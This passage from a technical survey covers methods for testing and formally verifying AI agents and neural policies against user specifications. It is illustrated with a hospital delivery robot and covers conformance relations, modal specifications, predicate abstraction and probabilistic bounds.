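*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) applies related ideas to language models. One language model divides a field into capabilities and writes test tasks for each. A program then uses the results so far to choose which capability to test next and to estimate the tested model's performance on the rest, so broad coverage requires fewer tests. However, the results only estimate how well the model does in each area, without giving preconditions or effects, and a language model, not the user, chooses the categories.

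*ATLAS* (2026) is closer to the hospital case. It recovers models of behaviour from the recorded runs of AI agents that do penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system). The models are automata, which are diagrams of states and steps, and a language model helps turn the detailed records into abstract states. Because the method relies on recorded runs, it may have the same problem as the program that saw only brown packages. The researchers plan to study whether users understand the recovered models, and to use the models as runtime monitors that detect departures from expected behaviour.

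### Behavior bounding

A user who cannot write a specification may still be able to show what she wants. *Behavior Bounding* (Wallace, 2009) used this idea to check software agents that stand in for human experts, such as pilots in simulated air combat. Trainees need a teammate that flies as a human would, so it is not enough for the agent to shoot down the enemy. Complete specifications of expert behaviour are hard or impossible to get, and Wallace considered experts better at performing a task than at explaining it.

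Behavior bounding works on recorded runs that list the states, the actions and the goals behind the actions. A program merges the expert's runs into a tree, with broad goals at the top, subgoals below them and single actions at the bottom. After one run, the tree requires every subgoal in the order the expert followed. Further runs loosen these requirements. Suppose a pilot reaches a waypoint by setting the altitude, computing the heading and setting the heading. If the pilot computes the heading first on the next run, the program drops the order between those two actions. If the pilot sets only the heading on a third run, the other actions become optional.

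The program builds a tree for the agent in the same way and compares the two:

- If the agent's tree allows nothing that the expert's tree rules out, the agent's behaviour is probably correct.
- If both trees have the same goals and subgoals, but the agent's allows orders or omissions that the expert never showed, the behaviour is probably wrong.
- If the agent pursues a subgoal in a place where the expert never did, the behaviour is wrong.

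This is already a conformance relation, with a specification that comes from examples. Even with no rules about order, a tree that groups sixteen different actions in pairs over four levels allows only about one in 640 million of their possible orderings.

Wallace asked five experienced programmers to find and repair one fault in each of two agents, once with their usual tools alone and once with a behavior-bounding report as well. They identified the faults significantly faster with the report (p = 0.0006), but it did not significantly change how long they took to repair a fault once they had found it (p = 0.85). The study was small, and Wallace had planted faults that seemed likely to show the method's strengths. The "expert" was a program, so the result does not show how well the method works with human demonstrations.

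In separate tests of fault detection, the method matched or beat two simpler methods in six of seven groups of experiments on a basic object-retrieval game. In a more complex 3D combat game, it found none of the faults in two of six groups. In the other four, only about one in five of the differences it reported was a real error.

This method misses faults when the merged tree becomes too loose. Suppose a porter checks the label, collects the parcel and checks the label again, but skips the second check on a quiet day. The porter has checked the label both before and after collecting the parcel, so the tree no longer contains an order between checking and collecting. A robot that always collects first and checks afterwards will pass, although the porter never worked that way.

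Wallace suggested that sceptical users could check learned systems with this method. But the method needs a record of the agent's goals and assumes that the agent doesn't learn while it works. A neural policy that turns camera images into wheel speeds has no list of goals to record.

### Objections to relying on a description

A description can only capture distinctions that its vocabulary can express. If the nurse leaves out "addressed", no query can reveal that the robot ignores labels. Leaving out a predicate can also make the description wrong. The proofs for discovered capabilities assume that the agent can move between any two detailed states that look the same in the user's terms. The vocabulary for the *Zelda* game left out which way the player was facing, but this did no harm because the player can turn round. The assumption fails if the nurse has no predicate for charge, because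 a robot that can deliver and one that cannot move because its battery is flat then look the same to her. Her predicates may also not fit what a neural policy responds to, which a later section discusses.

The answers also come from a simulated robot. *Asking the Right Questions* acknowledges that simulator errors can lead to errors in the model, and policies that worked in one simulator have failed on real machines and in better simulators. Verma and colleagues note that the program can query the real agent where mistakes are harmless. A ward could test the query about the wrong label with an empty box, but it could not test what happens when a patient falls in front of the robot. Assessment also requires the manufacturer's cooperation, and *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a 2024 dissertation from Arizona State University, warns that manufacturers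 may not support outside assessment if it places complex requirements on their products.

Rare outcomes are easy to miss. If the robot takes one parcel in a thousand to the wrong ward, the program must simulate about 3,000 deliveries to have a 95% chance of recording this error even once. Until it does, the description will omit the error, and the nurse may well read the omission as a guarantee that it never happens.

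Even with a correct description of the agent, the user still has to read it and judge the agent. That is easy when the description covers one instruction and three outcomes. But a robot bartender domain in *Asking the Right Questions* has 17 actions and 83 predicates, giving 2,822 places where a predicate could matter. Most readers would not notice a single missing precondition in a description of that size.

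### Comparing a written specification with the learned model

A program can take over part of the judging. The learned description of the hospital robot is a labelled transition system, in which each state is a possible combination of true and false predicates and each outcome of an instruction is a step from one state to another. With two parcels and two wards, the nurse's four predicates make eleven facts, so there are at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 states.

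The nurse's two sentences become one rule: after deliver(parcel, ward), the parcel must be in that ward or the robot must have reported failure. For every state the rule covers, the program checks that the rule permits every outcome in the model. This is ioco's comparison, applied to a model of the robot instead of the robot itself. The 90% and 7% outcomes pass, and the 3% outcome fails. If she tolerates bad outcomes in up to 5% of deliveries, the robot passes. If the description has made her worry about labels, she can add a rule that the robot must not deliver a parcel to a ward that isn't named on the parcel's label. The program will find the violation without running the robot again.

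Verma and colleagues say their models could support this kind of formal verification, and *ATLAS* describes plans to try it with probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to break a rule.

The program needs to examine each state only once, whereas a tester faces about a trillion possible sequences of forty requests. But this works only if the robot's behaviour depends on nothing except the eleven facts. A robot that goes wrong after its fortieth request has a memory that the model lacks. This assumption is a stricter form of the test hypothesis, because the nurse must now be able to name the states of the fixed model behind the robot.

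If the program finds a violation, the fault is real as long as the robot can take every step in the model. If it finds none, the nurse can rely on that result only if the model also contains every step the robot can take. Verma and colleagues prove that the first condition holds even when the vocabulary includes only some of the predicates in the agent's true model, but their proof of the second requires all of them. With a coarse vocabulary, then, the faults the nurse finds are real but there may be others, much as when a tester runs a finite set of sound tests.

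## What a specification permits where it says nothing

The program that compares the nurse's rule with a learned model checks only the states the rule covers. Suppose ward A has called the robot, a parcel is on board, and ward B presses its button. The trace so far is "?requestA, ?requestB", and the nurse's diagram has no step for the second call. A tester has to decide what the missing step means before giving a verdict on what the robot does next.

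Three states and six symbols make eighteen pairs, and the nurse drew steps for six of them, which leaves twelve such gaps. Seven involve inputs, such as ?pause while the robot is idle, and five involve outputs, such as !deliverB while only ward A is waiting. Ioco forbids the five outputs and leaves the reaction to the seven inputs open, although the nurse gave no more thought to one group than to the other.

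### Forbidden, ignored or free

On the strictest reading, everything the nurse didn't draw is forbidden, so the robot fails as soon as a run contains "?requestA, ?requestB". But the staff of ward B produce that trace by making a request, so every robot with a working call button would fail, including one that serves both wards perfectly.

Under a milder reading, the robot may accept the call, but the call must have no effect. Engineers sometimes complete a partial diagram this way, by adding a loop for each missing input. The robot must therefore deliver to ward A and stop, and it fails if it goes on to serve ward B.

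The most permissive reading lets the robot do anything in situations the specification doesn't cover. *Protocol Testing* (Bochmann and Petrenko, 1994) describes two relations that judge an implementation only on input sequences the specification defines. "Reduction" requires every output to be among the specified ones, and "quasi-equivalence" also requires the implementation to be able to produce all of them. A robot that always delivers and never reports failure is a reduction of the nurse's diagram, but it isn't quasi-equivalent because it can't give one of the two permitted answers. Reduction suits the nurse better, since she would probably not object to a robot that never fails. Barnett, Nachmanson and Schulte (2001) also choose reduction for software in *Conformance Checking of Components Against Their Non-deterministic Specifications*.

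Users who write a specification usually mean to leave a choice between two listed outputs, but they often leave out an input unintentionally, which can permit odd behavior. *Compositional Specifications for ioco Testing* (Daca and Henzinger, 2019) describes a drink maker whose specification covers requests for coffee but not for tea. A machine that makes coffee when it receives a request for tea conforms under ioco.

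Once ward B calls during a job for ward A, the robot may do anything until the tester starts a new run. No trace of the nurse's diagram begins with "?requestA, ?requestB", so ioco has nothing to compare. Suppose ward B calls at random, once an hour on average, and each job for ward A takes ten minutes. The chance of a call from ward B during any one job is about 15%, and over eight jobs it is about 74%.

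### A missing input as an assumption about the environment

In an interface automaton, if a state lacks an input, the environment must not send that input in that state. Daca and Henzinger read ioco's partial specifications in the same way. They treat a missing input as an assumption that the environment won't send it, and if the environment does, the implementation may react in any way. One interface automaton refines another if it accepts at least the same inputs and produces no extra outputs. The ward could therefore replace its robot with one that also handles a second call.

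An assume-guarantee contract states the two sides separately. Let A be the set of runs in which the environment behaves as assumed, and G the set of runs in which the robot does what it should. The robot meets the contract if

**runs(robot) ∩ A ⊆ G.**

For the nurse's diagram, A would exclude every run in which a ward calls while the robot is busy. If ward B calls anyway, the run falls outside A, and the fault lies with the person who pressed the button rather than the robot, even though that person has probably never seen the diagram.

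Contracts work well between engineering teams because each team can read the other's assumptions and build to them. The nurse, however, has made a promise about when her colleagues will press the buttons, without noticing that she made it. A dispatch program between the buttons and the robot could keep that promise by holding back ward B's call until the robot is idle. But no program should hold back ?pause, because people press a pause button in situations nobody planned for. An assumption that they won't press it is therefore close to useless.

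Assumptions are more useful for finding gaps. Daca and Henzinger propose a "friendly composition" of two specifications. A program finds states where one component can send a signal that the other doesn't expect, then removes every state from which the environment cannot prevent such a mismatch. If the dispatch program forwards calls immediately, the joined specification won't contain a call from ward B during a job for ward A. An engineer can read the removed sequences as a list of cases that nobody has thought through. She can then strengthen the specification, make more outputs observable, or test the components together.

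Demonic completion sends each input missing from a specification to a state where anything may happen. Daca and Henzinger object to it because it hides these cases. In their drinks machine example, completion enlarges one component's specification from 7 states and 9 steps to 10 states and 55 steps. The machine may then tell the customer that the drink is ready without having served one.

### Marking steps as required, allowed or forbidden

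The nurse could also settle each case explicitly. *A modal process logic* (Larsen and Thomsen, 1988) introduced modal transition systems, in which the specification's writer marks some steps as required and others as merely allowed.

*20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) explains why an ordinary diagram isn't enough to specify a system. One engineer specifies that a measurement system receives a request, polls its sensor and reports the value. Another specifies that it logs every value it polls. Read as complete descriptions, their diagrams contradict each other, because the first has no logging and the second has no requests. A single system can satisfy both if each engineer marks the other's steps as allowed.

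Formally, as Aceto, Fábregas and colleagues (2024) define it in *On the specification of modal systems*, a modal transition system has a set of states P, a set of actions A and two sets of steps, "may" (◇) and "must" (□), with

**→□ ⊆ →◇ ⊆ P × A × P.**

Every required step is therefore also allowed, and a step in neither set is forbidden. A relation R between the states of a specification and those of another system is a modal refinement if two conditions hold for every pair p R q:

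1. If p has a must step under a to p′, then q has a must step under a to some q′ with p′ R q′.
2. If q has a may step under a to q′, then p has a may step under a to some p′ with p′ R q′.

The other system refines the specification if some such relation R links their start states. A finished robot has no optional steps, so its may and must steps are the same. To refine the specification, it must have every step the specification requires and only steps the specification allows, and the same must hold in the states those steps lead to.

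The following specification settles the nurse's undecided case. To keep it small, we assume that ward B can call only during a job for ward A, and that the buttons are locked whenever the table lists no call.

| State | Step | Next state | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | ?requestA | A waiting | required |
| A waiting | !deliverA | idle | required |
| A waiting | !reportFailure | idle | allowed |
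| A waiting | ?requestB | both waiting | required |
| both waiting | !deliverA | B waiting | required |
| both waiting | !deliverB | A waiting | allowed |
| B waiting | !deliverB | idle | required |
| B waiting | !reportFailure | idle | allowed |

A failure report is forbidden while both wards are waiting, because staff couldn't tell which job it referred to.

A robot that always finishes its current job before starting the next has every step in the table except !deliverB with both wards waiting. If we pair each of its states with the specification's state of the same name, all five required steps are present and all seven of the robot's steps are allowed, so it conforms.

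A robot that always serves ward B first breaks condition 1, because it has no !deliverA step when both wards are waiting. Ioco would pass this robot if the table were an ordinary diagram, because !deliverB is a permitted output. The modal verdict is more useful to ward A, which might never get its parcel if ward B kept calling.

But "required" means only that the robot is able to take the step. A robot that serves ward A first once in a million runs still conforms. One observed delivery proves that the step exists, but if the robot's choices vary from run to run, no number of runs without one can prove that it doesn't. The requirement can also be too strong, because condition 1 applies to every state the robot can be in. If the robot sets off and finds that ward A's door is locked, its new state has no !deliverA step. The robot then doesn't conform, even though reporting failure is the right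 thing to do.

The nurse's original phrase, "deliver or report failure", has no exact equivalent in a plain modal system. If she marks both outputs as allowed, a robot that does nothing conforms, but if she marks both as required, a robot that never fails doesn't. Antonik and colleagues describe an extension, disjunctive modal transition systems, which lets a user require at least one step from a group. This captures her phrase but again allows the robot that only ever reports failure.

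She can also postpone a decision. The "loosest specification", in Aceto and colleagues' term, is a single state with an allowed loop for every action and no required steps, and every system refines it. If ?requestB is a required step into that state, the robot must accept the call and may then do anything, as under the free reading, but here she has chosen to allow it. *Behavioural Conformances based on Lax Couplings* (2025) covers another extension, which puts the labels in an order so that a refinement can also change labels along that order. She might write a general !deliver and leave the details for later.

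### Doing nothing wrong and doing something required

A robot can keep to the allowed steps and still be useless. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, in *Protocol Conformance for Logic-based Agents*, separate the two matters for software agents that exchange messages under a protocol. They define three levels:

- An agent is **weakly conformant** if it never sends an illegal message.
- It is **exhaustively conformant** if it also answers every legal input with at least one legal message.
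- It is **robustly conformant** if it also answers every illegal input with a special message, such as "not understood".

A silent agent is weakly conformant to every protocol. Ioco is closer to exhaustive conformance, since it counts silence as an output and forbids it where an answer is due. The robot that only reports failure passes both. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2003) point out in *Aspects of Protocol Conformance in Inter-agent Dialogue* that a conforming agent may use a protocol so narrowly that the dialogue can never reach its final state. To describe what such an agent lacks, they suggest a separate measure, protocol competence, which is how much of the range of legal messages an agent can use.

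The levels also differ in how easy they are to enforce. Endriss and colleagues prove that adding the protocol's rules to the knowledge of their logic-based agents makes the agents weakly conformant. One example agent challenges any information that comes from neither a friend nor an enemy, although the protocol permits only an acknowledgement or an end to the conversation. With the rules added, the agent no longer makes the illegal challenge, but it gives no answer at all. Endriss and colleagues believe that exhaustive conformance cannot be enforced automatically and that the designer has to build it in.

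Another option is robust conformance, under which the robot would have to reply that it cannot deal with ward B's call. Ward B could then send a porter. The nurse would need one more symbol, and because the policy was trained before she drew her diagram, a program that knows the diagram would have to recognise the unlisted call. The same reply would cover all seven missing inputs, so she would not have to foresee them. But it is a poor response to ?pause, and Endriss and colleagues warn that the replies may only clog the channel if illegal messages are very common.

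### Letting a program refine the specification

A program can also fill in a coarse specification without asking anyone. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) does this for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. The user writes the task in a small language called SpectRL, which has phrases for reaching a region, staying within safe limits, doing one thing after another, and choosing between alternatives. A program turns the task into a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are subtasks. Each subtask is to get from one region to the next without leaving a safe area.

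"Coarse" here means that the specification may be logically correct but gives the learning algorithm too little guidance. The system, AutoSpec, finds subtasks in which the learned policy succeeds too rarely and tries four kinds of change, in this order:

1. Shrink the target region to the part the policy has reached, and cut places where runs failed out of the safe area.
2. Add a waypoint based on the midpoints of successful runs.
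3. Shrink the subtask's starting region to the part from which runs succeeded.
4. Add a detour through another region that is already in the graph.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the new specification also satisfies the old one. This is because smaller regions and extra waypoints can only exclude runs, and a detour has to stay inside the original subtask's safe area.

They tested most of the changes separately in a simulated building with nine rooms:

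| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal is a blocked room | smaller target | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route has a dangerous narrow passage | smaller safe area | 30% | 75% |
| The route is long | waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is unreachable from some starting points | smaller starting region | 40% | 80% |

Part of the last gain probably comes from leaving out hopeless starting points. In a building with 100 rooms, success rose from nearly 0% to about 60% when AutoSpec was used with DiRL, an algorithm that explores subtasks systematically. With LSTS, which spreads its effort over all subtasks, some subtasks never produced a successful run, so AutoSpec had nothing to learn from. In five randomly generated 100-room buildings, success rose from about 20% to 50% or 60% (the paper gives both figures), and average running time rose from 240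 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec also helped a simulated robot arm get around an invisible wall.

AutoSpec guarantees that every run satisfying the new specification also satisfies the original, but not the reverse. Suppose the nurse asks for deliveries anywhere in ward A, and the policy never reaches the far bay. AutoSpec may remove the far bay from the target. Every successful run would still end in ward A, as she asked, but patients in the far bay would get nothing. AutoSpec has chosen the target based on where the policy succeeds, which may have little to do with what she wants. The change would still be worth showing to her, because she would learn that the robot has trouble with the far bay.

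### What the readings cost a user who wrote little

The gap appeared only when somebody drew the nurse's two sentences as three states. Written as separate temporal rules with time limits, both sentences still apply after "?requestA, ?requestB", so the robot must answer both wards.

The table compares the readings on five things that could happen while the robot is carrying a parcel for ward A. A false alarm means failing a robot that the nurse would have accepted, and a missed fault means passing one that she would have rejected.

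| What happens | Forbidden | Ignored | Free | Separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B calls, and the robot serves A and then B | false alarm | false alarm | correct | correct |
| B calls, and the robot serves B and forgets A | correct | correct | missed fault | correct |
| B calls, and the robot serves A and forgets B | correct | missed fault | missed fault | correct |
| Staff pause the robot to cancel the job, and it takes the parcel back to the store | false alarm | false alarm | correct | false alarm |
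| Staff pause the robot, and it drops the parcel and reports failure | correct | missed fault | missed fault | missed fault |

The forbidding reading fails every robot, so it misses no faults. A contract that assumes no calls or pauses during a job gives the same verdicts on the robot as the free reading, but also counts any such call or pause as a fault by the staff. A modal specification could get all five right, but only if the nurse thought of each case first. Settling a case can also create a new state, such as "both waiting", and the nurse then has six more pairs to consider for each new state.

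The free reading suits a protocol designer who knows what she is leaving open, but not someone who wrote little because little came to mind, and who never decided that a dropped parcel was acceptable. Separate rules suit the second person better, because a duty she wrote down still applies when something unexpected happens. However, they give the wrong verdict in both pause cases, and no default can get both right without information about why the staff pressed the button and what they expect afterwards.

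For those cases a checking program should report "undecided" and show her the run. Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that when a software specification and its implementation disagree, a person has to decide which is right. She can then mark the step as required, allowed or forbidden, so she only has to consider cases that have actually come up. With critical medication, however, the robot should stop and call for help after any input she hasn't covered, since a missed fault could harm a patient, while a false alarm only means that a porter has to walk over.

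## Whether a user's symbols can be tied to what a neural policy does

All these readings assume that the tester knows which symbols have occurred. If the abstraction function that derives them from the robot's sensor values is wrong, the verdict may be wrong under any conformance relation.

### Where the symbols come from

If the robot records coordinates, "in ward A" can be a rectangle on the floor plan, and the main source of error is the robot's uncertainty about its position. If it records camera images, somebody has to train a classifier, so the abstraction function is itself a neural network. If the evidence is text, such as a porter's note that a parcel is "with the sister on A", a language model may be needed to classify that as a delivery or not.

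Suppose a classifier names the right ward 99% of the time, and the robot takes one parcel in a thousand to the wrong ward. Over 1,000 deliveries, the tester can expect about eleven reports of a wrong delivery, and about ten of them will be false alarms.

The problem is worse if the policy and the tester rely on the same classifier. A robot that mistakes ward B for ward A will leave ward A's parcel in ward B and record !deliverA, so the trace looks correct. The tester needs a source of symbols whose errors are independent of the robot's, such as a scanner that reads a tag on each ward's door frame.

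### Two states with the same symbols

A user's symbols can be correct and still leave out something the policy responds to. Suppose the robot delivers when its battery is above 30% and otherwise reports failure, but the nurse has no symbol for battery charge.

| What the nurse's symbols record | Battery | What the policy chooses |
|---|---|---|
| ward A is waiting, parcel on board | 40% | !deliverA |
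| ward A is waiting, parcel on board | 25% | !reportFailure |

The policy is deterministic, because the same full state always leads to the same choice, but it looks random to the nurse. If she counts 93 deliveries and 7 failure reports in 100 requests, the 7% measures how often the battery was low during those runs. She may conclude that the robot has a 7% chance of failing, but on a busy evening it might report failure every time.

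The robot's next output also depends on how many trips it has made since it last charged, because each trip uses some charge, even if the symbols are the same each time. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, 2016) examines this problem for the lists of preconditions and effects that planning programs use. It shows that simple ways of abstracting a solvable real problem can produce a description with no solution, or one whose solutions fail in reality. For example, if the nurse's description of "deliver" requires only that the parcel is on board, a plan for ten deliveries in a row satisfies the description, but the robot may stop after the sixth. The paper proposes both more expressive description languages and algorithms that can find correct plans despite a flawed description.

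One response is to add symbols until the policy's choice depends only on them, which could take a great many for a neural network. The other is to keep the symbols coarse and build a model that includes every choice the policy might make in any state they describe. This model is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot occur.

### Policy predicate abstraction

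Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, showed how to build an over-approximation of a neural policy's behaviour. Their method uses four notions:

- A **state** gives every variable, such as a position or a load, a whole number within fixed limits.
- The **policy** π chooses one action in each state.
- A **predicate** is a linear condition on the variables, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y.
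- An **abstract state** records which predicates are true and which are false. It stands for all the states that give those answers.

The user also supplies a start condition and an unsafe condition, and the program has to determine whether the policy can get from one to the other. It draws a step from abstract state A to abstract state A′ under action a if there is at least one state s for which all of the following hold:

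1. s belongs to A.
2. Action a is possible in s.
3. Action a can lead from s to a state in A′.
4. π(s) = a.

Ordinary predicate abstraction, an older technique for verifying software, uses only conditions 1 to 3. Condition 4 brings in the neural network.

If the abstract model is safe, so is the policy. Suppose the policy could get from a start state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to an unsafe state. Each step meets the four conditions, so it also appears in the abstract model, and together the steps form an abstract route from start to unsafe. Therefore, if the program finds no such abstract route, no real one exists.

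The argument doesn't work in the other direction. One state in A may lead into B, and a different state in B may lead to an unsafe state, even though no single run does both. The abstract model then contains an unsafe route that the robot can never take.

Finding no fault therefore proves that there is none, but a reported fault may be a false alarm. With learned capability descriptions in a coarse vocabulary, a reported fault is real, but finding none does not prove that there are none.

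### A small example

Vinzent and colleagues illustrate the test with two variables, x and y, each between 0 and 5, and the single predicate x ≥ y. We can read x as the robot's charge and y as the reserve it must keep. The action "work" is possible when x ≥ y and lowers x by 1. The robot starts with x ≥ y, and x < y is unsafe.

The 36 states fall into two abstract states, "enough charge" with 21 and "too little" with 15. Leaving the policy aside for now, the program asks a solver for whole numbers that satisfy

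**x ≥ y, x′ = x − 1, x′ < y.**

One solution is x = y = 1. There is therefore a step from "enough" to "too little", and the abstract model is unsafe.

Now add a very small network with two outputs, and let the policy choose the action with the larger one. The output for "work" is max(x − y, 0), and the output for "recharge", which sets x to 5, is always 0.5. Taking the larger of a number and zero is the operation called ReLU, from which engineers build many networks. Condition 4 adds one more requirement for the solver:

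**max(x − y, 0) > 0.5.**

For whole numbers, this means x is at least y + 1. Then x − 1 is still at least y, so the solver finds no solution, which rules out the unsafe step. Recharging cannot lead to "too little" either. The policy is safe, although the symbols aren't enough to tell exactly when it recharges.

With real networks, this test takes a lot of computation. Every ReLU unit has two cases, so 128 units have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations. Vinzent and colleagues therefore first let the variables take fractional values, which allows them to use Marabou, a solver designed for neural networks. If there is no solution even with fractions, there is none in whole numbers. The example does have a fractional solution, in which x = 1.7 and y = 1, and the robot keeps working and ends up with a charge of 0.7. The program then splits the problem into x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 and tries again, continuing until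 it finds a solution in whole numbers or, as happens here, rules out every case.

### Benchmarks and limits

The policies in the experiments were networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each. They had learned four kinds of planning problem by trial and error. In Racetrack, a car must not hit a wall. In Blocksworld, the number of blocks on the table must stay below a limit, and in the 8-puzzle, certain tile positions are unsafe. In Transport, a truck must not cross a bridge while carrying too heavy a load.

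The researchers chose the predicates by hand. In Blocksworld, the method proved every start state safe once the predicates covered everything except the cost of moves. In the 8-puzzle, it did so for 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states. In Racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, at which point the abstraction no longer simplified anything. A program that ran the policy from all 1,000 start states settled Racetrack in less than a second but ran out of memory on all the other problems.

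The calculation was sometimes faster with the network than without it. A fixed policy visits far fewer states than a system that may take any action, and this can save more time than the solver spends on the network.

The proofs depend on an exact model of the surroundings, and the predicates have to be conditions on the network's input variables. This works for a policy whose inputs are coordinates, but a 640 by 480 pixel colour image contains 921,600 numbers, and no simple linear condition on them means "in ward A". The policy may also choose an action that is impossible in its current state. The run then stops, which doesn't count as unsafe, so a robot that freezes in the corridor can pass.

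### Letting failed proofs choose the predicates

A year later, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice of predicates. They adapted counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in which a program uses every false alarm to improve the model:

1. The program starts with no predicates and builds the abstract model. If the model has no unsafe route, the policy is safe.
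2. If there is an unsafe route, the program looks for real states that could follow the same actions, ignoring the policy. If there are none, it adds predicates that explain why and returns to step 1.
3. If there are such states, it runs the policy on each of them. If the policy chooses every action on the route, the program has found a real unsafe run.
4. If the policy chooses a different action in some state s, the route contains that step only because of another state in the same abstract state, where the policy does choose the required action. The program adds predicates that separate the two states and returns to step 1.

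In the battery example of step 4, the robot reports failure in one state, where the charge is 25%, and delivers in the other, where it is 40%. The program could add the predicate "charge below 40%" to separate them. The policy's threshold is 30%, so the predicate is only approximate and further rounds may be needed. The process always ends, because every round divides at least one abstract state and there are only finitely many states to divide.

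The table shows some results for policies that ignore the cost of moves:

| Problem | Units per hidden layer | Result | Time | Predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 64 | safe | 1.4 minutes | 20 |
| 6 blocks | 64 | safe | 1.6 hours | 34 |
| 8 blocks | 16 | safe | 8.1 hours | 64 |
| 8 blocks | 32 | none within 12 hours | – | – |
| 8-puzzle | 16 | unsafe | 4.7 minutes | 50 |
| 8-puzzle | 64 | safe | 11.7 hours | 128 |

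Of the 27 policies, the program proved 14 safe, found unsafe runs for 6, and reached no result for 7. The researchers also translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, an established verification program. nuXmv found some of the unsafe runs much faster, but it didn't prove any policy safe.

This approach suits a user with few symbols because her vocabulary only has to express the start condition and the unsafe condition. The program finds the other predicates itself, and she never needs to read them. If the policy is unsafe, she gets a concrete run, which she can judge without knowing how the program found it. Within its narrow range, the method spares her much of the work of choosing a vocabulary. Whether that range has grown since 2023 matters a great deal for robots like hers.

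### What verification programs can do in 2026

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that the most mature programs check a single decision. The user describes a set of inputs and an undesirable output, and the program determines whether any of those inputs produces that output. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the program checks that no distance reading within the sensor's margin of error makes the policy drive forward.

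*LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) summarises a talk in which the verification researcher Taylor Johnson said that current programs of this kind can analyse networks with around 100 million parameters. Most of that work has been on image classification.

But the nurse's sentences are about whole runs, and a policy that makes an acceptable choice at every step can still go wrong as small errors add up. Marzari and colleagues conclude that, for checks over many steps, scale is the main obstacle and researchers still lack standard benchmarks. Policies with an internal memory are even harder to check, because a verification program usually allows for more memory contents than any real history could produce and so may report faults that cannot happen. Transformers, the networks behind language models,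 are also difficult because many solvers are built for networks made of linear pieces, and a transformer's attention mechanism is not made that way.

A newer group of methods starts from the output and computes the whole region of inputs for which the policy makes an unsafe choice. On a small benchmark called VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one called RF-ProVe covered 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. On a simulated moon lander, RF-ProVe covered about 76% of the region. Marzari and colleagues suggest using such regions to find bugs and collect training data. The regions might also help in choosing symbols. If the region where the hospital robot reports failure were roughly "charge below 30%", the nurse would know which symbol she was missing. But this would work only for inputs that people can interpret, which again excludes raw images.

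### Policies that choose at random

Some policies are random, choosing each action with a probability that depends on the state. Two states with the same symbols may then have different probabilities, so no single probability is correct for the abstract state. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a range. Their model, an interval Markov decision process, is a graph of abstract states in which each step has a lowest and a highest possible probability.

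Suppose that at any junction the robot takes a wrong turn with a probability between 1% and 3%, depending on details that the symbols omit. On a route with three junctions, the chance of at least one wrong turn is at most 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%. Bacci and Parker prove the general version. If the state s belongs to the abstract state ŝ, then

**P(failure within k steps from s) ≤ P_max(failure within k steps from ŝ).**

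P_max results from making the worst choice at every point, both among the states ŝ stands for and among the probabilities in each range. Unlike the nurse's 7%, the bound is therefore guaranteed to hold for every state with the same symbols, including those a tester never visited.

To build the model, a program calculates the smallest and largest values of each network output over a region of states and converts these values into probabilities. If the resulting range is too wide, the program splits the region and repeats the calculation.

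Bacci and Parker tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units on three simulated tasks. For a policy that has to keep a ball bouncing, they proved that failure within 20 steps was impossible. When they divided the states into regions differently, the upper bound on the probability of failure for the same task was 0.63. For a car that must not run into the one ahead, the bounds over seven steps ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the settings. A low bound is therefore informative, but a high one may only mean that the regions were too coarse. These were typically the most steps the program could analyse in three hours. For the hardest task, balancing a pole, the limit was six steps, whereas a robot takes thousands of control steps to make a delivery.

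### Action codes

One symbol may also stand for a long series of actions. !deliverA, for example, includes entering the ward, opening the drawer and waiting until somebody takes the parcel. Vaandrager and Wißmann (2023), in *Action Codes*, give a formal account of how to translate between the two levels. An action code assigns each abstract action at most one sequence of concrete actions, and no sequence may be the beginning of another. A code for the hospital robot could look like this:

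| Abstract action | Concrete actions |
|---|---|
| !deliverA | enterA, openDrawer, parcelTaken |
| !deliverB | enterB, openDrawer, parcelTaken |
| !reportFailure | sendMessage |

The nurse could not add an action !offerA with the sequence "enterA, openDrawer", because when the drawer opened, the translating program could not determine whether to report an offer or wait for a delivery.

The theory uses two operators. Contraction, α, turns a detailed model M of the robot into a model over the nurse's symbols. Concretization, γ, turns her specification N into a detailed one, which permits anything once the robot does something the code cannot translate. The main guarantee is that

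**α(M) ⊑ N if and only if M ⊑ γ(N),**

where ⊑ means that the model on the right can match every step of the model on the left, and can keep doing so from the states they reach. A tester who works only with the nurse's symbols and establishes that the contracted robot conforms to N therefore also knows that the detailed robot conforms to γ(N). Vaandrager and Wißmann checked almost all of their proofs by computer. In its basic form, the equivalence holds for every robot and every code. They also give a stricter γ that permits less, but the code must then cover every output the robot may give in reply to an input that the code uses.

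Testers were already using such translators. In one study of card readers for internet banking, a single abstract input stood for a USB command, a four-digit PIN and the OK key. In another study, of software for the encryption protocol DTLS, a translator combined several messages into one output, and the researchers found four serious security vulnerabilities.

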